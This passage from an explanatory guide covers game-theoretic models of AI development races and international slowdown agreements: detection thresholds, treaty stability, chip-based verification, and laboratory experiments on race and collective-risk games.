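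The opening move also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds players who start unsafely and then copy their rival. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reconstructed that model, the most common strategy is to always act unsafely when the maximum risk is 10%, to start unsafely and then copy at 60%, and to start safely and then copy at 90%. Two copiers who both start unsafely stay unsafe, so a modeller who allows copying should include both safe and unsafe openings.

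### When knowing more raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues' warning that knowledge of capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous came from a model in which the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of that model but let luck affect the result. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning is

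1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If two equal states are racing and one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6 and to 88% when m is 20.

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, since doing so is unlikely to change who wins. States that learn they are close have a strong reason to sacrifice safety for a small edge. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from revealing close races outweighs the benefit of revealing distant ones only when m is high. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. The race is always at least as safe when states don't know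 even their own capability.

In their formulas for a race in which any lead wins, a wider known gap makes the leader more cautious. If enmity is 0.5 and the states know they are 0.1 apart, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If they know they are at least 0.5 apart, the leader takes every precaution.

However, openness can make a decisive race safer, depending on the spread of capabilities. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1, making them public lowers the average risk from 56% to 42%. If they are spread between 0 and 5, it raises the risk from 3% to about 10%. This is because disaster threatens mainly when both states are weak if capabilities are private, which becomes very rare as the spread grows, but whenever the states are close in capability if capabilities are public, which becomes rare more slowly. A modeller should therefore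 vary the spread of capabilities as well as m.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had four missiles to its own 40, so better information might have calmed that race. But when the Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik that they were just behind in space, they sped up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its neighbours. These cases show that both effects are possible but not which is more common, because the gap and the decisiveness of each race are easy to judge only afterwards.

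The development of the atomic bomb suggests that m can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. As the estimates narrowed and success became more predictable, secrecy and spending grew.

### Whether openness helps

Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency seems to conflict with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that openness can make a decisive race more dangerous. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what rivals can see and whether they can respond. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn how capable their rivals are, choose a safety level once and can't react to what the others then do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see whether a rival is keeping pace, and each holds back because the other would notice and could respond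 if it didn't. A small lead also brings these firms only slightly higher profits, never outright victory, and Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that openness helps in that kind of race.

The models are less reassuring about races in which developers can see each other's progress and a small lead is enough to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes such a race, in which verification slows development but adds instability near the end, when one side might break out and win.

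Seeing a rival's conduct sooner can also do harm if firms distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm fears that its rival may be of a type that never stops. In one of their examples, a race brings disaster after about a year on average, and each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes three years to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it takes one year, each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first, so neither ever stops. If it takes six months, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival will soon see it and follow. Partial transparency can therefore be worse than very little. This result depends on stops being irreversible, so before testing different lags, a modeller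 should decide whether a paused developer can resume.

Developers also reveal progress indirectly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability so that others can defend against it. Dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, so a rival also learns from the warning that it may be falling behind. Suppose 60% of such findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up if it thinks the sender is more than 40% likely to be advanced. If every finding were published, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories have more to lose when the rival speeds up, so they keep more of their findings secret. In equilibrium, only 40% of published warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after some warnings but not others.

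Paying laboratories to publish more warnings then makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one, but the share from advanced laboratories stays at 40%, so the faster race can't be detected from the warnings alone. Even so, Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident if the sender's only reward is the lower risk. The result also depends on the rival being able to catch up, because news of progress discourages a rival that is too far behind.

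### Choosing the horizon, the lag and the starting gap

The horizon and the observation lag should be set together, because the outcome depends on how much of the race remains when one rival discovers that another has abandoned restraint. RAND's two-country model shows this with the numbers and the grim trigger used earlier. The table gives the longest time acceleration can stay hidden without becoming worthwhile.

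| Average rounds until AGI | Longest lag that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | none, even one round is too long |
| 5 | 2 rounds |
| 10 | 4 rounds |
| 20 | 7 rounds |

These figures come from a model in which a country starts every round level with its rival. If hidden progress instead accumulated into a lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, shorter lags would be enough to end restraint.

A modeller can first set the length of a round to the shortest time in which a developer could change its plans, perhaps a month or a quarter. The number of rounds then follows from forecasts of when the technology will arrive. The modeller should not tell players which round is the last. Nobody can respond to what happens in that round, so every player has reason to race in it. Knowing this, players have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning can remove restraint from every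 earlier round. A random ending avoids this problem, and the chance of ending can rise over time if the study is about behaviour near the end. The modeller should also report the ratio of the final prize to the income from each round, since the same number of rounds can represent a near race or a distant one depending on that ratio.

The observation lag is the time between a change in a developer's pace and the point at which its rivals are confident enough to respond. The gap between finishing an AI model internally and releasing it is a reasonable minimum. Rivals may need longer if they can't tell from one release whether the developer has sped up or was lucky. Comparing runs with no lag, a realistic lag and double that lag will show whether the result depends on it. If restraint fails even with no lag, greater transparency can't make it work, and the modeller should look at the payoffs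 instead.

A model must set two starting gaps, one between the developers and one between the leader and the safety threshold. In the example with a 15% hazard, a leader at the threshold will wait for its rival only if its lead is less than about 2.3 years of full-speed work. Two firms that are level with each other and past the threshold will pause only if they are past it by less than that same distance. Many models start everyone level and safe, so they leave out the cases in which nobody will slow down.

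The effect of a wider gap between developers varies across models. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A sensible minimum is to run the model with level developers, with a lead that the laggard can close before the finish, and with a lead that it can't, each at low and high hostility. The laggard's private belief about the gap should be a separate input, because the American missile build-up followed from what the Air Force believed the Soviets had rather than what they actually had.

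## Putting a ban or an agreement into the model

A ban or a treaty is meant to make restraint firmer through promises, inspections and penalties. The simplest way to model one is to fix every developer at a lower speed and compare the result with the race, as Gan does with the common rule. This shows how much an agreement would help if everyone kept it, but not why agreements are hard to keep, because no developer in the model can break one. All of Gan's developers would sign, for example, and the difficulty appears only when one of them can secretly return to full speed.

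### The moves an agreement adds

An agreement gives each developer several new choices, and a modeller has to settle something about each.

| Move | What the modeller has to decide |
|---|---|
| Join or stay out | whether the agreement starts without everyone |
| Comply or cheat | how much cheating gains, and whether it can win the race |
| Inspect | how often inspectors catch a cheater, and how often they accuse an honest party |
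| Punish | what punishment costs the cheater, and what it costs those who carry it out |
| Withdraw | how much notice a party must give |

A modeller who leaves out a move is in effect assuming that it causes no trouble. A role-playing exercise in which the organiser enforces every treaty the players sign wrongly leaves out three of the five moves.

### How often inspectors must catch a cheater

Suppose a developer gets a payoff of 3 each period from complying with an agreement, and cheating adds 2. Once inspectors catch a cheater, the agreement ends and the cheater gets 1 each period forever. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff one period away is worth 90% as much as the same payoff now.

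Complying for ever is then worth 3/(1−0.9), or 30, and life after detection is worth 1/(1−0.9), or 10. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheater in any one period. A developer that cheats now gets 5. From the next period on it has 10 if inspectors caught it, and 30 if they didn't and it goes back to complying. Complying is at least as good if

30 ≥ 5 + 0.9 × [10d + 30(1−d)]

30 ≥ 32 − 18d

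d ≥ 2/18, or about 11%

The developer faces the same comparison every period, so if cheating once doesn't pay, cheating repeatedly doesn't either. Quite weak inspections are enough to deter cheating here. With an 11% chance of detection each period, a persistent cheater would last nine periods on average before being caught.

In a technology race, however, a cheater might also win. Suppose that in each period cheating has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 100, which ends the game. The condition becomes

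30 ≥ 5 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.9 × [10d + 30(1−d)]

30 ≥ 35.65 − 17.1d

d ≥ 5.65/17.1, or about 33%

The requirement triples because the cheater expects an extra 5 from the prize and because a winner escapes punishment. Inspections that meet this standard deter a developer that calculates correctly, but one that cheats anyway would still win before anyone caught it about 14% of the time.

The next table varies the chance of winning and the developer's patience.

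| Chance per period that cheating wins | Detection needed, discount factor 0.8 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| 1% | 36% | 15% | 6% |
| 5% | 84% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | impossible | 57% | 18% |
| 20% | impossible | impossible | 35% |

Where the table has "impossible", even certain detection is not enough, because the cheater still gets one period's chance at the prize.

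So far the model has treated winning as safe, which leaves out half of the mixed motive. Suppose the cheater believes that winning in secret has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which it would count as a loss of 200. The expected loss is 40, so the value of the prize falls from 80 to 40, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 33% to 15%. Convincing a developer that the technology is dangerous can therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections can.

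If inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest developer in 5% of periods, and each false accusation ends the agreement, complying is worth only 23.8, so the developer has less to lose by cheating. The detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 11% to 21% without the prize, and from 33% to 56% with it. More sensitive inspections usually bring more false alarms, so a modeller should not raise the detection rate while leaving the false-alarm rate at zero.

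### Punishments that the punishers want to end

Permanent punishment is a strong assumption. If everyone returns to racing as punishment, the payoffs of the developers that kept the agreement also drop from 3 per period to 1, and they would all gain by forgiving the cheater and restarting the agreement. The next table shows what happens if they do so after some time.

| Length of the punishment | Detection needed, no prize | Detection needed, 5% chance of the prize |
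|---|---|---|
| 1 period | impossible | impossible |
| 2 periods | 58% | impossible |
| 5 periods | 27% | 81% |
| 10 periods | 17% | 51% |
| For ever | 11% | 33% |

Game theorists have shown that sufficiently patient players who keep meeting can sustain any feasible outcome, including full cooperation. Barrett objects in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this result assumes the parties can't renegotiate, when they often do. If three or more players can renegotiate, there may be no treaty that sustains full cooperation. Larger breaches call for harsher punishments, which also hurt the punishers more, so the threats needed to deter the largest breaches are the least credible. A modeller should therefore treat punishment as a choice that also harms the punisher, and check that the players would still make it.

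### Why broad agreements fail where they would achieve most

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study what countries can achieve through a treaty that no third party can enforce. In both models, they can achieve little if many countries share the resource. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes the usual three-stage model of the problem. First, each country decides whether to join. The signatories then choose their actions to maximise their combined payoff, and finally each outsider does what is best for itself. The treaty is self-enforcing if no signatory would gain by leaving, no outsider would gain by joining, and the signatories would not want to change its terms.

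In a simple version of his payoffs with ten countries, each unit of effort brings a benefit of 1 to every country, and a country that makes q units bears a cost of q²/2. An outsider makes 1 unit, since more effort would add more to its cost than to its benefit. If there are k signatories, each makes k units, because every unit benefits all k of them.

| Signatories | Effort of each | Payoff of each | Payoff of one that leaves |
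|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With k signatories, a country gains (k−1)(k−3)/2 by leaving the treaty. This is positive whenever k is above three, so the treaty keeps at most three members. With three members, total effort is 16 units, compared with 10 without a treaty and 100 if all ten countries chose jointly.

A stable treaty can have at most three members however many countries there are, while the potential gain from cooperation grows with the number of countries. If there were only three countries, they could sign a treaty that raised each one's payoff by 2, and they would keep it. With ten countries, full cooperation would raise each payoff by 40.5, but the treaty would collapse. When a country leaves the full treaty, each of the other nine cuts its effort from 10 to 9. The leaver loses 9 from their cuts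 and another 9 from its own, but saves 49.5 by making less effort. The nine could deter it with a credible threat to abandon the treaty, but the threat isn't credible because they get 41.5 each by carrying on and 9.5 by stopping.

Other formulas for costs and benefits allow larger treaties, but Barrett notes that in two well-known cases these treaties can sustain full cooperation only when its outcome is almost the same as that of no cooperation. A treaty can also attract every country by requiring very little, and countries may agree only to what they would have done anyway. The number of signatories and the rate of compliance are therefore poor measures of success, so modelers of a ban should report how much it slows development.

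A modeller can't apply Barrett's limit of three countries directly to AI, because it depends on efforts adding up, as in the sum rule. Under the weakest-effort rule, each country has a strong reason to stay in an agreement as long as all the others do. The limit also doesn't matter if only two or three states can build the technology, since an agreement could still include them all. However, an outsider in Barrett's model only benefits from cleaner air that others provide, while an outsider in a technology race may also win the race, which makes staying out more attractive.

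Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter a country from leaving can also deter it from cheating, without further penalties, because the worst thing a cheater would do is behave like an outsider. This works for breaches the other members can see. In the compliance example without the prize, a developer that quits openly gets 5 once and then 1 a period, worth 14 in all, while one that cheats and is never caught gets 50. Cheating may therefore be harder to deter than withdrawal when developers can build the technology in secret.

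### When a known threshold enforces the agreement

Barrett then adds a catastrophe that strikes every country if total effort falls short of a threshold. In his example, 20 countries with the same payoffs as above must contribute 600 units of effort in total, or 30 each, to avoid it. A country that cuts its effort from 30 to 1 saves 449.5 in costs and loses 29 in ordinary benefits, so it gains 420.5 before counting the catastrophe. But its cut alone takes the total below the threshold, so if it would lose more than 420.5 from the catastrophe, it keeps its promise without inspectors or penalties.

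This is a stag hunt. Doing almost nothing is still an equilibrium, because no country can reach 600 alone, and the treaty is needed to move all the countries to the better equilibrium together. Barrett says that in such cases nature enforces the agreement. If the catastrophe is smaller, with a loss between 50 and 420.5, avoiding it is still worthwhile for the group, but no treaty in this example achieves that.

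Whether the treaty holds depends on whether countries know where the threshold is. Suppose the catastrophe costs each country 1,000 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 400 to 800. The group does best by making 800 units, which guarantees safety. But a country that cuts its share from 40 to 3.5 saves about 794. It loses 36.5 in ordinary benefits, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 9 percentage points, which costs it another 91. The country still comes out far ahead, as would any other country that did the same. If the threshold were known to be 600, the average of that range, the threat of the same catastrophe would hold the treaty together.

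Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe does not cause this problem, because countries can act on its expected size. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found the same contrast in a laboratory, where most groups avoided crossing a known threshold and none avoided crossing an uncertain one.

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would escape control, so a model with a sharp, known danger line makes an AI agreement look much easier than it would be. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries negotiate a line, a list of early warning signs at which specified development steps slow or pause. This would help them coordinate on when to act. But a developer that crossed a negotiated line wouldn't trigger a catastrophe by crossing it, as it would in Barrett's model, so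 the parties would have to penalize violations themselves.

### What each tool changes

Verification raises the chance of catching a cheater, while other tools reduce how high that chance must be for the agreement to work. The table applies these other tools to the compliance example with the prize, where the required chance starts at 33%.

| Tool | Change in the example | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
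| Sanctions | a caught cheater gets 0 a period instead of 1 | 22% |
| Side payment, for the receiver | gets an extra 1 a period while the agreement lasts | 20% |
| Side payment, for the payer | pays that 1 a period | 71% |
| Sharing the technology | the prize falls from 100 to 50 | 18% |

Sanctions can also give countries a reason to join. In the ten-country example, suppose signatories refuse to trade with outsiders, and each side loses 4 for every broken trading relationship. A country that leaves the full treaty would lose 36 in trade, more than the 31.5 it gains by free-riding, so all ten stay. But if only three others have joined, a country that joins loses trade with six outsiders and does better to stay out. Joining is worthwhile only once at least seven others are in. Sanctions have turned the decision to join into a stag hunt, so a modeller should start some runs with few members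 to see whether the treaty grows.

The nine remaining countries would each have to give up 4 to punish a leaver, and they might prefer not to. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. He thinks they were credible in the ozone treaty mainly because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside it, which gave members their own reason to restrict trade. Members of an AI agreement could have a similar reason if engineers and investment moved to whichever country stayed out. Unlike ordinary sanctions, refusing to sell advanced chips to a cheater would also slow its project and so lower its chance of winning.

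A side payment makes the receiver less tempted to cheat, because it has more to lose, but makes the payer more tempted. Payments between identical developers therefore do more harm than good. They make sense when one side gains much more from the agreement than the other. Even then, the problem becomes how to make the payer keep paying, as Barrett found with the ozone treaty, under which rich countries paid poorer ones.

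Sharing technology avoids some of this difficulty. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that promised money could stop paying once the laggard had dropped too far behind to resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard's threat to resume racing credible, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. The pact doesn't need perfect monitoring by either side.

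When the prize is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A likely reason is that a distant laggard poses too little threat for the leader to make concessions, while a close one has too good a chance of winning to give it up. A modeller can't test this with identical developers. The shared discoveries must also be separate from the forbidden technology. If they speed up a secret project, they raise the chance that cheating wins. In the compliance example, raising that chance from 5% to 10% increases the required chance of detection from 33% to 57%.

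### Penalties that fall only on those who promised

A common objection to sanctions is that they also suppress harmless innovation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines this objection with the evolutionary race model described earlier, again with unsafe developers working 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more on average than two safe ones. At a risk of 20%, for example, they earn 0.6 each instead of 0.5. Penalising all unsafe work when the risk is this low makes developers safer but reduces their earnings. A regulator could avoid this by penalising unsafe work only when the risk is high, but it seldom knows the risk when a technology is new.

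Their reply is to let developers choose whether to commit to safety. Before each race, two developers can both promise to be safe. A penalty slows down only a developer that breaks its promise, so one that refuses to promise can take risks freely. The most successful kind of committed developer is safe only with a partner that has also promised, and otherwise takes risks too. At a risk of 60%, two committed developers earn 0.5 each, while a developer that refuses gets only the 0.3 that comes from mutual risk-taking. Refusing therefore leaves a developer worse off when the danger is high, but better off when it is low. In simulations by Han and colleagues, developers came to promise when the danger was high and refuse when it was low, without anyone measuring the risk. The results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty. If punishing slowed the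 punishing developer as much as the cheater, some developers promised and then cheated.

For a dangerous technology, the reply is weaker than it looks. In the model, a one-in-three chance of losing everything counts as acceptable innovation because the developer that took the risk bears the loss. When the hazard is shared, even a developer that refuses openly endangers those that promised. The model also assumes that a developer always finds out when its partner has cheated. With ten developers instead of two, a single refusal would require the committed ones to abandon safety, which is the threat that Barrett's signatories would not carry out.

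A more practical answer to the objection is to verify what developers are doing closely enough that permitted work can go on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to make an agreement cheaper to run and easier to accept than shutting down data centres would. In a model, this verification raises the payoff from complying.

### What a modeller can assume about detection

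Most proposals for verifying an AI slowdown rely on controlling the specialised chips that train large AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight such proposals and divided verification into three parts: watching the chips in declared data centres, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. The chance of catching a cheater differs so much between the three that a model of the agreement should use a separate probability for each.

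| Way of cheating | Reasonable assumption about detection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden work in a declared data centre | high | inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use, with shutdown as a last resort |
| Diverting new chips | high, lower for small quantities | very few firms make the chips and their key parts |
| A large hidden data centre | fairly high, lower if well concealed | satellites can see the cooling equipment |
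| A small hidden data centre | low | it resembles an ordinary building and employs few people |

Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the owner hides the site well, the smallest site they can detect may hold anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has located the data centres of 15% and traced nearly 16 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. If an agreement could track all new chips from the start, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once.

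A cheater will choose the site where the chance of being caught is lowest compared with the chance of winning. Suppose inspectors catch 60% of cheaters per period in declared data centres, where cheating has a 5% chance of winning, and 10% in small hidden ones, where it has a 1% chance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement needs detection rates of at least 33% in declared centres and 15% in hidden ones, so it fails because of the hidden sites, even though they are slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that better algorithms keep increasing what can be done with small amounts of computing power, and that developers can split a large training run between several small sites. The model should therefore raise the chance of winning from a hidden site over time, and an agreement that holds in its first years may fail later with the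 same inspectors.

Experts disagree about how easily a violation could be hidden. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten would largely agree about declared sites, but they think finding hidden ones becomes unmanageable as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose small sites. However, methods that monitor AI chips would fail if thousands of consumer devices could do the work instead. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other American, Chinese and European researchers, says that verification methods vary in maturity and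 need more research and testing.

Part of the disagreement is about politics. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible and leave aside law, business and sovereignty. If a government refuses to let inspectors question its engineers, much of what AI Frontiers relies on is unavailable. A modeller can make access part of the bargaining, so that the parties choose how much inspection to accept and the chance of detection depends on their choice.

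If three independent detection methods each have a 10% chance of catching a cheater in a given period, together they have a 27% chance, and five have a 41% chance. Detection methods are rarely independent, though. An underground site with its own power supply may evade both satellites and checks of electricity records, while a whistleblower could still report it. A modeller should count methods that fail for the same reason as a single method.

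Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that complying is the rational choice. The inequality in the compliance example expresses the same condition. Nobody can yet measure the chance of detection, so the most useful result a modeller can publish is the lowest chance of detection at which the agreement holds, calculated separately for each way of cheating. Inspectors and engineers can then judge whether they could achieve it.

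## Testing the model on people in experiments

The calculations so far assume that developers correctly identify and make the choice with the highest payoff. Experiments with paid participants can test that assumption. Researchers have used such experiments to study rivalry and shared disasters, but almost always in separate experiments.

### Turning payoffs into paid choices

An experimenter tells participants how many points each outcome earns and how much money a point is worth. Without payment, participants can choose restraint without giving up any money. Few people would agree to risk their own money, so the experimenter usually simulates a disaster by handing out money and then taking it back. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) uses a fictional flood. Participants got $3 for taking part and up to $2.50 more for tokens they kept. If a group contributed too little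 to flood protection, its members had an 80% chance of losing their remaining tokens.

The instructions can use neutral wording or describe the situation being modelled. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, called their public good a "project" and described punishment as assigning points. Neutral wording helps isolate the effect of the payoffs. Descriptive wording also brings in what participants already think about, say, AI companies, which is useful if the modeller wants to study those attitudes but can otherwise distort the results. Running both versions shows how much the wording matters.

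To find out what causes a change in behaviour, the experimenter runs several versions of the experiment, called treatments, that differ in one respect, and assigns participants to them at random. The experimenter should also register the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Registration makes it harder to claim afterwards that such a result was predicted.

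### An AI race with private risk

Between June 2024 and July 2025, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired online participants, who played two companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Points earned | Steps forward |
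|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 1 | 1 |
| safe | unsafe | 0.6 | 1 |
| unsafe | safe | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 2 | 1.5 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. For a player who had been unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

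Here is an invented race of six rounds with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's points | B's points | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | unsafe | safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | safe | safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |
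| 6 | safe | safe | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 7 |

A wins with 9.4 points from the rounds and 100 from the prize. A was unsafe in half the rounds, so it has a 30% chance of losing all 109.4 points, and its expected earnings are 76.6. B keeps 7.6 points for certain. If B had been unsafe in the last round, the players would have tied, each with 59 points and a 30% chance of a setback, and B's expected earnings would have been 41.3 instead of 7.6. A player half a step behind therefore has a strong reason to take a risk. The difference of 33.7 points was worth about 67 pence, at £2 per 100 points.

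The loser never faces a setback, however unsafe it has been. *Humans Are More Diverse* kept this rule when it had language models play the race. At a maximum risk of 90%, this rule can make losing more profitable than winning. A player that is safe in the first round and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points on average with no risk, while the winner's expected earnings are 11.8. If a setback wiped out both players' earnings, as a shared hazard would, the follower's expected earnings would be less than 2. The experiment therefore tests how people behave towards a rival, but it can't show whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that harms everyone.

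### Two failed predictions and an unexpected pattern

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's choice among six gambles before the race to predict how often that person chose unsafe development. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and neither prediction held in their main analysis, which covers 338 people.

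| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The choice of treatments may partly explain the first failure. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, it would be an equilibrium for both to be safe, and another for both to be unsafe, at any maximum risk from about 52% to 92%. Both registered treatments, 60% and 90%, fall in that range, so players in either would have reason to do whatever they expected their rival to do. A modeller who wants a treatment to change behaviour would do better to choose values on opposite sides of a crossover. However, once players can copy each other, the model predicts much safer play at 90% than at 60%, and the participants didn't behave that way.

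Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. Participants in it acted unsafely more often, although one figure caption reverses the difference. The evidence that risk affected behavior is weak. The difference is barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant in regressions that account for paired players influencing each other. The treatments also ran on different dates and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% treatment but 23% in the 60% treatment. The regressions adjust for nationality, but random assignment would have guarded better against such differences between the groups.

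The more interesting results came from analyses that the two researchers had not registered. Players tended to follow their rivals. If a player had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high when the rival had just been unsafe as when the rival had just been safe. In the registered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

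The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less well supported. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was significant only when the analysis also included each player's first choice. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those ahead slightly more likely to stay unsafe. People who often take risks also tend to be ahead, so these data can't cleanly separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of their tendency to take risks. A follow-up could separate the two by giving randomly chosen players a half-step head start.

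The paper's evolutionary model roughly matches the observed choices, but the best fit needs a lot of noise. At that noise level, a player switches to a strategy that earns 50 points more than its own only 62% of the time when comparing the two, versus 50% if earnings made no difference. The fit therefore only weakly supports the idea that participants were calculating their best strategy.

Because the rival and the prize were the same in every treatment, the experiment doesn't show how much competition itself increases risk-taking. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, varied the competition in tournaments where the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive tournament, fewer than 10% of participants played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants,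 or when they couldn't see what the winners had done. Openness about rivals' choices can therefore make people more reckless if the winners took risks and got lucky.

### When the whole group shares the loss

Another line of experiments includes the shared disaster that the AI race lacks. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six people each start with €40 and contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects €120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise they all lose it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. An equal share of the target is €20.

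| Probability of disaster | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% were not mistakes, because players who cared only about money did better by risking the disaster. At 50%, paying and not paying were worth the same. Only the groups that failed at 90% passed up something that would clearly have benefited every member. Even at 90%, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out in a study of language models playing this game, everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium, since nobody can reach the target alone. Ten groups per treatment is also a small sample. If the probability of disaster had no effect on behaviour, a gap at least as wide as five successes against one would still appear about 14% of the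 time.

Later studies have used the 90% version as a standard baseline, including *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), which compares groups of people with groups that delegate their choices to software agents. Other studies have made the players unequal, as real developers are. Waichman (2019) reports that groups succeeded more often when their members stood to lose different amounts than when all members were identical, but that unequal wealth made no significant difference. Differences between players therefore don't always make cooperation harder, though nobody in this game could gain by overtaking the others. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could share how they felt and what they expected, although committed free riders didn't change their behaviour.

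Success depends heavily on knowing the threshold a group must reach. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, where the threshold was uncertain, the ten members of each group that failed could propose a target and pledge contributions before they played. They agreed on a collective goal, but nothing held them to it, and they contributed too little to be safe.

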